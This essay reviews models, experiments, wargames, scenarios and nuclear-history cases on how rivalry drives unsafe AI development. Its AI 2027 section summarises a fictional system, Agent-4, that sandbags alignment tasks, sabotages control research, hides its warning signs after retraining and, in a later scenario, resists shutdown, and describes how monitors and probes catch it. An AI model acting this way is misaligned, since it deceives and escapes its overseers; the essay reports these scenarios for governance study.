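Suppose the true hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.12 a year, but both firms believe it is 0.08, which is below the example's cutoff of 0.1. Firms that knew the true hazard could pace, but these firms prefer to race. Pacing carries no risk of disaster and, if the firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year, is worth 5 times their current annual profit. They believe racing is worth about 5.6 times that profit, when it is really worth about 4.5 times. They also expect a 55 per cent chance of disaster during ten years of racing, when the true chance is 70 per cent.

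These firms see two thirds of the true hazard, but a pacing agreement between them would fail even if they saw slightly less than five sixths of it. It would also fail if only one firm made this mistake and its rival estimated the hazard accurately, because the mistaken firm would expect to do better by racing whatever its rival did.

Risk compensation also occurs here. If a fix reduced the hazard from 0.12 to 0.08, firms that had been pacing would start to race, and the chance of disaster within ten years would rise from zero to 55 per cent. If firms wrongly believed the fix had worked, the chance would rise to 70 per cent. These figures apply to work that makes it less dangerous to go beyond the threshold. Work that raises the threshold faster encourages pacing, because firms that pace then give up less growth. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the cutoff would fall to 0.06, and even firms that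 believed the hazard was 0.08 could pace.

The firms also have to know where the threshold is. If two firms both overestimate their containment, they might keep a pacing agreement perfectly and still be slightly above the true threshold. If the hazard there is only 0.02 a year, the chance of disaster within ten years is 18 per cent.

### Models that rivals cannot see

AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by adding a delay between developing a capability and deploying it. An undeployed capability produces neither profit nor danger, and the firm's rival can't see it. A firm can therefore break a pacing agreement in secret for the length of the delay. By the time its rival notices and starts racing, the firm has a lead that the rival can't close.

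If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails whatever the delay. If it is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay. Between the two, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Their formula gives these limits for the example above, still with a constant hazard and a discount rate of 30 per cent:

| Hazard per year above the threshold | Longest delay at which pacing can survive |
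|---|---|
| 0.08 | None |
| 0.12 | About 8 months |
| 0.15 | About 22 months |
| 0.20 | About 4.6 years |
| 0.30 | Any |

The lengths depend on invented numbers, but they illustrate how secrecy and underestimation combine. If the true hazard is 0.15 but the firms believe it is 0.12, the longest tolerable delay falls from 22 months to 8, because firms that think cheating is less dangerous need closer monitoring.

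Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. In the basic race model, by contrast, publishing everyone's capabilities often raises the risk, because teams choose once and can use information about a rival only to decide how many precautions to drop. Firms that can respond to each other can use the same information to detect cheating, and the risk of being caught discourages it.

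### Whether a worse catastrophe deters anyone

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that rivals won't become more careful as the possible disaster gets worse. In his model, two players each decide whether to deploy AGI first. The leader pays the cost of deployment and takes all or most of the prize. If the system is misaligned, both players suffer the same loss.

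Suppose the winner takes everything, deployment costs 10, the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and each player would lose 500 in a disaster. The expected loss from disaster is 100 whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out when the player compares the two. The player therefore deploys if 80 per cent of the prize is worth more than 10, which happens when the prize exceeds 12.5.

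But a leader that counts the expected loss from disaster comes out ahead only if the prize is worth at least 137.5. If the prize is worth between 12.5 and 137.5, a player deploys at an expected loss because it would lose more by letting its rival deploy. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the loss from a disaster is 1,000 instead of 500, the region extends to 262.5, but players still deploy from 12.5.

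The players in this example know the danger exactly, but Tan then lets a player believe that its own system is safer than its rival's. If the player thinks its rival's system has a 78 per cent chance of being safe, two percentage points below its own, the expected loss from letting the rival go first rises from 100 to 110. That extra 10 equals the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy for almost any prize. This motive grows with the severity of the disaster, so an actor that is very worried about AI and slightly overconfident in its own safety work can be the most eager to deploy first.

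*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. In its model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster if the state wins, while pausing carries none. A state that pauses is slower but can still win. The harm from a disaster, *C*, is measured against the value of a safe win, which is 1. *C* can be any size here, whereas in the basic race model it would be 0, because a disaster there is no worse than losing to a bitter enemy.

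For two equally capable states, their formulas give the following thresholds. (What they call the winner's advantage works like enmity, and their technological uncertainty is the inverse of decisiveness, or how surely a small lead wins.)

| Enmity | Decisiveness | A state pauses if its rival pauses | A state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | *C* is at least 1.6 | *C* is at least 8.9 |
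| 1 | 5 | *C* is at least 0.8 | *C* is at least 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 10 | *C* is at least 0.8 | *C* is at least 5.9 |

With an enmity of 1 and a decisiveness of 10, both states race if a disaster is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause. When one state is ahead, there is also a range in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

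*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, takes the same side. According to Roussel and colleagues, it treats the race as a problem of trust and argues that restraint is the only sound strategy for rational states, because racing maximises the threats of great-power war and loss of control.

Tan disagrees with Roussel's group because their models make different assumptions about what happens when one side holds back. In Tan's model, a player that waits leaves its rival to take the same gamble at the same odds, so waiting makes nobody safer. In Roussel and colleagues' model, restraint reduces the danger. In the case above, if two equal states are racing and one pauses, its chance of winning falls from 50 to 18 per cent, but the risk of disaster falls from 15 to about 12 per cent. If both pause, the risk falls to zero.

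Changing that assumption turns one result into the other. If a state that paused while its rival raced had no chance of winning, the risk of disaster would be 15 per cent whether it paused or not. The cost of disaster would then cancel out, and the state would race however large *C* was.

Tan attributes the difference to timing. He compares his paper with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation becomes stable once the cost of misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. In his view, their model describes players who can still choose whether to start a race, while his describes players already in one, who take it for granted that the other side will go ahead. This helps reconcile the papers, but it also shows how much Tan assumes, since his players never consider what would happen if both sides waited.

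In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends on whichever firm is more capable. When two firms are level, one can therefore lower the hazard by slowing down only if the other would slow down too. Because the model covers both cases, its result seems the more useful one: fear of disaster can restrain a developer that expects its rival to respond to its restraint, but has much less effect on one that expects its rival to race regardless.

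Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence for this is weaker than their mathematics. It is mainly open letters, opinion polls, and the summits and safety institutes of 2023 and 2024, and a government can found a safety institute without having decided to give up a race. Two of the researchers also work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their 15 per cent risk is an estimate based on surveys, and survey answers in this field vary widely.

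They treat the cost of disaster as an objective fact and leave beliefs about it to later work. Mistakes about the probability of disaster matter too. If the states in the first row of the table thought racing was half as risky as it is, neither would join a pause unless a disaster were at least 4.2 times as bad as a safe win is good, up from 1.6 times when they judge the risk correctly.

Tan predicts that "warning shots", accidents that fall short of a global catastrophe, won't stop the race, because the winner will still take everything. That follows if the players already knew the danger, but if they had underestimated it, an accident could lead them to raise their estimate. In the pacing example, firms that raised their estimate of the hazard from 0.08 to 0.12 after an accident would go from having no reason to slow down to having one.

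### Changing the payoffs

Tan's remedies change what players stand to gain or lose. A regulator could require a developer to deposit money before deployment and keep the money if the developer released its system without independent safety certification. Only the leader would bear this cost, so it doesn't cancel out. To remove the suicide region completely, the penalty would have to be twice the loss each player would suffer in a disaster. Tan admits that nobody could deposit that much against a global catastrophe, but a smaller sum would still make players wait longer.

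The other remedy is for the winner to share the prize. If a disaster means a loss of 500, the loser would have to receive about 48 per cent of the prize for players to wait as long as they should. Tan also considers letting rivals verify each other's progress. He expects this to calm the race while both are far from AGI, but a laggard that learns its rival is about to finish might deploy an unsafe system in desperation. He therefore recommends combining verification with a shared prize. Stafford and colleagues describe a similar frustrated laggard, and the risk of such desperation qualifies Fudenberg and Koh's case for openness.

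*The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, proposes a trade instead of a payment. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. A leader that promised money might stop paying once the laggard was no longer a threat. Under this bargain, the laggard could start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. The bargain doesn't require perfect monitoring. When the rewards for coming first are high, however, it works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. The leader would also have to choose carefully what to share, because sharing could make a hostile laggard strong enough to gamble.

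## Experiments, wargames and written scenarios

All of these models assume something about how developers make decisions. Researchers can also put people in a simulated race and see what they do, or write out a race event by event. In an experiment, they can isolate a cause by changing one thing and keeping everything else the same. A wargame is too loosely controlled for that, but its players may try moves that no modeller thought of, and people who run it many times can notice players' habits. Writing a scenario tests whether a story is consistent, but a consistent story can still be very unlikely.

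### An experiment with a known risk

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. The instructions never mentioned AI. In every round, both players choose between Safe development, which moves their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

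Unsafe development also earns more points within each round. Two Safe players earn 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earn 2 each. If the two players choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

Only the winner can suffer a setback, which wipes out everything they have earned in the race. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

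The pair does best if both players always choose Safe, in which case each can expect 59 points. If both always choose Unsafe under the 90 per cent maximum, each can expect 6.8. But each player is tempted to choose Unsafe, because doing so just once is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe. In a nine-round race, that choice carries only a 10 per cent risk, even under the highest maximum, and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

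Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected participants' taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict how often those participants chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time under the 60 per cent maximum and 56.4 per cent under the 90 per cent one. At those rates, a typical winner had about a one-in-three chance of losing everything in the first group and a one-in-two chance in the second.

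Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group after seeing how people had behaved in the other two. Its members chose Unsafe more often, 64 per cent of the time. But they played months later, and about 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer significant in regressions that accounted for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk. So the experiment offers only weak evidence that people played more safely when the danger was greater.

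Someone who believed the maximum risk was 60 per cent when it was really 90 would underestimate the danger by a third, which is enough to make disaster certain in some versions of the basic race model. But participants in this experiment played much the same way at both levels, so correcting that mistake might have changed nothing. Correcting a belief that the maximum was only 10 per cent might have made them a little more careful.

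### What the players seemed to respond to

When the results did not support their predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people to see how each race had unfolded. The clearest pattern was that participants imitated their opponents. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe choice as after a Safe one. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later.

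The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has less support. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds that a participant would switch to Unsafe were about a third higher for each step the participant was behind. This estimate is barely significant, and only in an analysis that accounts for the participant's first choice. By contrast, among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers, but Unsafe choices are how players get ahead, so it is hard to separate the effect of being ahead from the habits that put a player there.

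A search through many patterns will turn up some by chance, so these results need to be confirmed in a new experiment. Even the imitation effect is less certain than it first appears. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a type of analysis that allows for some pairs being generally more reckless than others, and in that analysis the effect was less than half as strong and narrowly missed statistical significance.

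The experiment also differs greatly from an AI company's decision about whether to trust its containment. The prize was worth £2, and a setback cost only the winner's own earnings, whereas an AI disaster could also harm the loser and everyone outside the race. This changes the incentives. Under the 90 per cent maximum, a player could do well by deliberately staying slightly behind and letting the rival take the risk, but coming second in an AI race would not protect a company from a shared disaster.

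The participants knew the danger, because the instructions explained how to calculate it and the screen showed each player's current risk in every round. The experiment therefore tests how people race when they know the danger, and can't test underestimation. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that races can produce unsafe outcomes even when people don't underestimate the risk, because competition makes the risk more worth taking. Their results are compatible with that, but every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition increased risk-taking.

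Researchers could test the effect of underestimating risk without deceiving participants by letting each one estimate the risk from a few trial runs. By chance, some would see too few failures and become too optimistic. If half the participants then faced a rival and half played alone, researchers could see whether optimism leads to more Unsafe choices only when participants have a rival.

### Language models in the same game

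Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself, and compared them with 340 of the human participants. In the first five rounds, the human participants chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models chose Unsafe most often, at 73 to 83 per cent.

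The models also reacted differently to the size of the danger. The next table gives the rounded percentage of Unsafe choices for people and for the five models whose full results Pham and colleagues report. The human figures start from the second round, and each model's figure comes from only ten races.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
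| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models responded to the danger more consistently than people did. Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, switched abruptly from choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk to almost never choosing it at the highest.

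People varied much more than any one model. Pham and colleagues grouped all the players by what happened in their first five rounds and found eleven common patterns. People followed all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's play fell into three, all mostly Safe. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people but didn't play as they did, since about half of its play fitted none of the patterns.

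People and models differed most in how attitudes to risk affected their choices. People's measured willingness to take risks was almost unrelated to what they chose. When Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive to a model's prompt, changing the executive from very cautious to very bold raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a developer asked one of these models whether to go ahead, the answer might depend more on the wording of the question than on the risk.

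It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave their main comprehension test to a different, smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round had changed the race only 22 per cent of the time and expected earnings only 17 per cent of the time. More capable models may well do better, but a model that recalls the rules correctly may still misjudge who is ahead.

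### A wargame about the race

Players in a wargame have far more choices than Safe and Unsafe. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which players race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Three of the researchers helped design the game and ran it between September 2020 and July 2024.

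Two teams play governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft or Tencent. Each turn, every team divides its research effort and takes up to two other actions it invents, such as proposing a treaty or hacking a competitor. Teams commit to their moves without knowing the others' choices, and they can keep their moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens.

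In the games, companies almost always began to race each other when research was public. They often told governments that safety was important but gave it a low priority internally. Governments were slow, and they usually made policy in response to the last problem instead of preparing for the next one. In some games, governments took strong action on safety early and then moved on to other goals.

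The race models leave out many moves that players made in the wargames. In most of those models, a developer that is behind can only take more risk or give up. In the games, teams stole research by hacking and tried to bribe a rival's employees, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Careless safety work by an American company could provoke an attack if the team playing China thought the company was endangering everyone. So dropping precautions can make a developer less secure even before its system does any harm.

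Players also agreed to slow down and then cheated. In one example, the team playing Microsoft signed a treaty not to advance AI until the safety research was complete, then continued in secret. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model allows for this kind of hidden progress. The games also show that players often began to negotiate only when somebody was about to finish, and usually ran out of time before finding terms that both governments could accept.

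Many of these players understood the danger. At least 39 of the 43 games included someone with expert knowledge, and in at least ten, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. They therefore seem more likely to have raced despite knowing the danger than mainly out of ignorance, though a catastrophe in a game does the players no real harm.

### How the rules shape the endings

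Several teams often build the most advanced AI in the same final turn. Each team then rolls dice to determine whether its system is safe, and a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending. If three teams finish together and each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all three are safe is about 51 per cent. In the basic race model, the chance of a safe result would be 80 per cent, because only the winner's system matters.

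That difference comes from the rules, as do some of the apparent findings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early, so the fact that governments usually fall behind is less informative. Several teams can finish together because a research breakthrough has become public, sometimes because the facilitator introduced it. Facilitators also differed in how they judged the safety of an advanced system. The game therefore can't show how likely containment is to fail, or how accurately developers would estimate that likelihood.

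The players' ideas are better evidence than the endings, because players choose whether to start a secret project, but the facilitator judges whether it succeeds. The evidence is still informal. The three facilitators filled in their standard record for only 17 of the 43 games and drew up the list of patterns mostly from memory, notes and discussion. They give no count for most patterns, so "often" and "usually" are their impressions. Groups generally heard of the game by word of mouth, and players at its five conference sessions came from the effective altruism community, where concern about AI risk is common.

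Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these biases and report that running the game has made them much more worried that an AI race could lead to war. They may have learned something real from it, but they were largely watching people follow rules the researchers themselves had written.

### AI 2027 and the vote to continue

Written scenarios give writers even more control, since the writers decide what every character does. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the most detailed account of this subject's central decision. A small group must decide whether to stop when a company has evidence against its own system and a rival is close behind.

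By September 2027, OpenBrain, an invented American company, has built Agent-4, a system better at AI research than any person. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, and together they make a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week. At that pace, stopping for two months would mean giving up nearly nine years' worth of progress. DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival, is two months behind.

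An older system, Agent-3, helps monitor Agent-4 and finds that it gets better at some alignment tasks when random noise disrupts its workings, as though it had been using part of its ability to do those tasks badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also detect a lot of thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes when neither is relevant to its work. Each of these signs could be a harmless quirk, but together they suggest that Agent-4 is sabotaging the research meant to control it, and in the story it is. It plans to make its successor, Agent-5, serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

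The safety team writes a memo, and somebody leaks it to the New York Times. After a public outcry, the government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee. The people involved disagree about what the evidence means and what a delay would cost:

| Who | What they believe | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Worried researchers | Agent-4 may be misaligned, and the whole project depends on it | Stop using Agent-4 inside the company |
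| Other researchers and executives | The evidence is inconclusive, and slowing down would give up the American lead | Keep going |
| OpenBrain's chief executive | Pretends to have no preference | Add safety training and monitoring, and continue at almost full speed |
| White House officials | The country will lose to China if it stops building more capable AI, but OpenBrain is becoming too powerful | Tighter government control |

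The story splits here into two endings. In the race ending, the Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Two changed votes would have reversed the decision. No new facts emerge before the vote, so the outcome depends on how a few members weigh an unclear warning against obvious competition from a rival.

OpenBrain then retrains Agent-4 and makes a few other quick changes, and the warning signs disappear. Its leaders are too easily convinced that they have dealt with the danger, when Agent-4 has only become more careful. The scenario combines the two paths to disaster: the Committee first takes a risk it knows about because of competition from DeepCent, and the leaders then come to believe that the risk has gone. An outsider who arrived a month later would find people who underestimated the danger, although they had heard an accurate warning and voted against it.

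By November, DeepCent has fallen three months behind. China's leader, now also afraid of misaligned AI, offers large concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" In October their reason for not slowing down was that DeepCent was close, and now it is that DeepCent is further behind. Any lead, large or small, can be used to argue for continuing unless someone says beforehand how large a lead would be enough to pause.

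### Proof that comes after the pause

The forum writer StanislavKrym, in *StanislavKrym's Shortform*, summarises how the slowdown ending differs from the race ending. OpenBrain treats Agent-4 as a suspect and cuts off the shared memory that its copies use to coordinate. New evidence then establishes Agent-4's guilt, and the company replaces it with a more transparent system. OpenBrain also merges with its former American rivals. China races ahead in both endings, but in the race ending the American and Chinese systems take control.

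In this ending, the Committee gets proof only because it restricted Agent-4 before it had any. Some members had correctly called the evidence inconclusive, but nobody was likely to find anything better while Agent-4 kept its memory, its role in the company's security and its control over much of the research. A company that waits for conclusive evidence before restricting a system may be waiting for evidence it can find only by restricting the system.

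A pause does not require conclusive evidence either. Suppose, using invented numbers, that pausing would give DeepCent an even chance of finishing first, and that its system would then have a 50 per cent chance of being safe. If OpenBrain still finished first, its redesigned system would have a 90 per cent chance of being safe. Committee members value a safe American win at 100 points, a safe Chinese win at 30 and a disaster at 0. Pausing is then worth about 53 points, so a member should vote to pause if they think Agent-4 has more than about a 48 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If a pause gave DeepCent only a one-in-five chance of finishing first, that threshold would fall to 25 per cent.

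The members' estimate of DeepCent therefore matters as much as their estimate of Agent-4. In the story, the executives assume a slowdown would certainly give DeepCent the lead. They could have asked how long the tests would take and how much of a two-month lead would remain afterwards. A majority vote does little to prevent this mistake when all the members hear the same briefings.

All this makes the vote a useful exercise for anyone who might one day sit on such a committee, but it doesn't make the story probable. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance. Adding detail makes a story more vivid but less likely. *AI 2027* doesn't claim to know how things would go. It considers it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4, in which case the Committee would have had nothing to vote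 on. *AI 2027* also says, in a passage that *AI 202X* quotes, that it doesn't endorse many of the actions in its slowdown ending and that this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment.

### A closer race and a system that resists

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depends on Agent-4 being easy to stop. Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity while people spend weeks arguing about whether to shut it down, so it has the time and access to act first. *AI 2027* says escaping would be a poor move for Agent-4 because someone would probably notice eventually, while a system that stays and looks trustworthy will get to design its successor. That is reasonable while OpenBrain still trusts Agent-4, but much less so once the company is about to shut it down.

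AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* starts from a version of Agent-4 that doesn't accept being shut down. AI Futures, which wrote both scenarios, thinks a system this capable and this misaligned might plausibly fight back. OpenBrain therefore has to be able to stop Agent-4 as well as discover that it is misaligned. A company could estimate the danger correctly, vote to pause and still fail because it had overestimated its ability to enforce the pause.

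In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain dominates the American industry. The newer scenario gives it two strong competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each one month behind, because AI Futures saw several companies competing for the lead at the start of 2026. If OpenBrain spent two months on tests while its competitors kept going, it would fall to third place. This makes the executives' argument against a pause stronger than it was in *AI 2027*, though the evidence against Agent-4 could be the same.

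But these competitors are all American, so the US government could order all three companies to stop for the same two months, and none would fall behind the others. OpenBrain did not have this option with its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The government would still have to worry about China, and it would have to act within a month of the first warning.

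## Historical cases of dangerous technology built under rivalry

Scenario writers decide how strong the evidence is and how close the rival is, but people in real weapons programmes had to guess at both, and historians can now check some of their guesses. In 1942, American physicists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb exploded with more than twice the force its designers expected. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility into a city. People in all three programmes had a rival in mind, but it is surprisingly hard to show that the rivalry caused the danger.

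### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how, in the summer of 1942, a group led by Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller was studying whether an atomic explosion could set off a much larger fusion explosion. Teller noticed that such explosions would be hotter than anything that had ever happened on Earth. The heat might make atomic nuclei in the air or the sea fuse, and each fusion might release enough energy to cause more, until the fire had spread around the planet. A single test, whether German or American, could then kill everyone.

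Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, that the fire might spread. Compton recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending humanity. In the basic race model, his enmity was below 1, even towards Hitler. The group immediately did more calculations, which convinced everyone, including Teller, that the fire could not spread.

The fullest surviving version of the argument is a secret report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, a year after the first test. The wartime reasoning was probably similar. It compares the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose:

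1. Nitrogen nuclei that fuse release energy, which heats the air around them.
2. Electrons in the hot air radiate energy. Air is transparent to this radiation, so most of the energy escapes.
3. The fire can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it.

Where the three physicists did not know a number, they chose a value that made ignition more likely. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they collided fast enough. Energy losses still exceeded energy gains at every temperature. The margin was less than a factor of three at the highest temperatures, but a bomb would have had to burn more than a thousand tonnes of nuclear material with perfect efficiency to heat enough air that far. The physicists nevertheless called for further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

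Accounts differ on how confident the physicists were that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. According to two of the race-model papers, by Emery-Xu and colleagues and Stafford and colleagues, they worried until the first test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945. But the physicist Hans Bethe told an interviewer that he had been completely certain, according to *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts". He was defending the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to exaggerate the contrast. When the flash at Trinity lasted longer than he expected, James Conant, one of the project's leaders, briefly thought that the atmosphere had caught fire.

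In 1979, two researchers at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory confirmed that the physicists were right, calculating that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. Ord criticises how the wartime group reached its answer. Secrecy ruled out outside review, the scientists badly wanted their country to have the bomb, and a handful of people decided on behalf of everyone else that the checking was good enough. He thinks they could have asked one team to argue as strongly as possible against going ahead, and another to repeat the analysis independently. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* defends them on the grounds that some of the best physicists of their generation did the calculations and reviewed them together. That is a fair defence of their diligence, but everyone who reviewed the work belonged to the project.

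Rivalry did not stop the physicists from checking, perhaps because only a few of them were needed to do the calculations in 1942 while the rest of the project carried on. An AI developer that has to stop work for months to test its containment faces a much harder choice.

### A rival that had already given up

The physicists' fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first, but it proved mistaken. The German chemist Otto Hahn had discovered fission, and Germany had a secret nuclear project by the spring of 1939. In April 1942, its physicists showed that a reactor could produce more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. Germany could also have afforded a bomb. Ord notes that it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. But the German physicists did not press for a larger programme, the government gave their work a lower priority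 in 1942, and the project never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

Because the Americans did not know this, they considered a second weapon, radioactive poison. In late 1942 they began to fear that Germany had been running a reactor for years and might use the radioactive material to poison Allied food. By the middle of 1943, some leading atomic scientists were working out which isotopes would poison people most effectively. They stopped when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to attempt such an attack.

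Fear of a German bomb had started the project, but work continued after Germany surrendered, ten weeks before Trinity. The project's leaders had always wanted bombs before the war ended, and the war with Japan was still going on. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to take up the subject, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb. Ord thinks some of the project's scientists might have stopped work if they had learned in time that Germany had given up trying. By 1945, however, the project had a large staff and its bombs were nearly finished.

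Better information might also have made the race worse. Ord expects that the Americans would have gone faster if they had known before 1942 how well Germany was doing. If the Germans had known about the American programme in 1942, they would very likely have expanded their own instead of cutting it back. Public information has much the same effect in the basic race model.

### Castle Bravo

By the early 1950s, the United States was racing the Soviet Union to build hydrogen bombs, which get much of their energy from fusion. The first American device, Mike, exploded with a force of 10.4 megatons in November 1952, but it weighed 80,000 pounds and filled a three-storey building. In August 1953, the Soviet Union tested a smaller device that a bomber could carry. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history written for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, reports that the Americans responded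 with an emergency programme to produce a deliverable weapon. Some scientists, senators and generals believed that the future of the free world might depend on the programme's first test, Bravo.

The programme's scientists set off Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Ord gives the expected yield as 5 megatons, Brookings' *Castle Bravo* as roughly 5 to 6, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* as 6 to 7. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

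The designers had misunderstood the fuel, which contained two kinds of lithium. They expected lithium-6, about 40 per cent of the total, to contribute to the explosion and the rest, lithium-7, to be inert. But fast neutrons from the explosion split lithium-7 into helium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses very readily. According to Ord, the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6.

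Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. It overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation, as well as American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The task force had to evacuate three atolls quickly. One of them, Rongelap, was 125 miles from the explosion. By Kunkle and Ristvet's figures, anyone who had stayed there would have received about 180 roentgens from Bravo, which is enough to cause radiation sickness.

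The islanders were still at home partly because the previous test, Mike, had gone well. Before Mike, the planners had moved everyone off the test atoll and put the people of the nearest inhabited atoll on a ship. They had also asked outside oceanographers whether the explosion might cause a tsunami and commissioned a study of whether the dust could cool the Earth. Mike then produced surprisingly little local fallout, apparently because most of it went into the upper atmosphere. The planners concluded that their fears had been unrealistic. Budgets were also tighter, so they decided to make every effort to avoid evacuating islanders for the 1954 tests.

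They based this conclusion on a single large test. As with clean test runs of an AI system, one success rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent. Bravo also used a different fuel from Mike.

The Americans were in a hurry because of their rivalry with the Soviet Union, but little evidence suggests that haste caused the lithium mistake. Ord points out that the scientists had spent much longer on their yield calculations than the wartime group had spent on atmospheric ignition. They probably would have gone ahead with the test even if they had known the true yield, since they had knowingly set off 10 megatons in 1952. But they would have had good reason to evacuate the islanders first. An underestimate can therefore do serious harm even when it doesn't affect the decision to go ahead, because developers also use the estimate to choose precautions.

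Los Alamos National Laboratory says that public outcry over the accident contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. But the treaty came nine years after the accident, and both countries kept testing underground. Tan's prediction that a "warning shot" won't stop a race fits this case fairly well.

### Why one calculation was right and the other wrong

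Experts from the same laboratory made such a large mistake about fusion with Bravo in 1954 that Ord doubts anyone in 1945 could have put the chance of a major error in the atmosphere calculation below 1 per cent. Even 1 per cent would be far too high for a risk to all human life.

The two calculations had different aims, though. The Bravo designers wanted a best estimate of the yield, which could turn out too high or too low. The physicists who studied the atmosphere wanted to know whether a disaster could happen even if they had several numbers wrong, so they chose values that made one more likely. Even if they had been wrong by a factor of three about how readily nitrogen reacts, they would still have been safe, because the margin was that small only at temperatures no bomb could produce.

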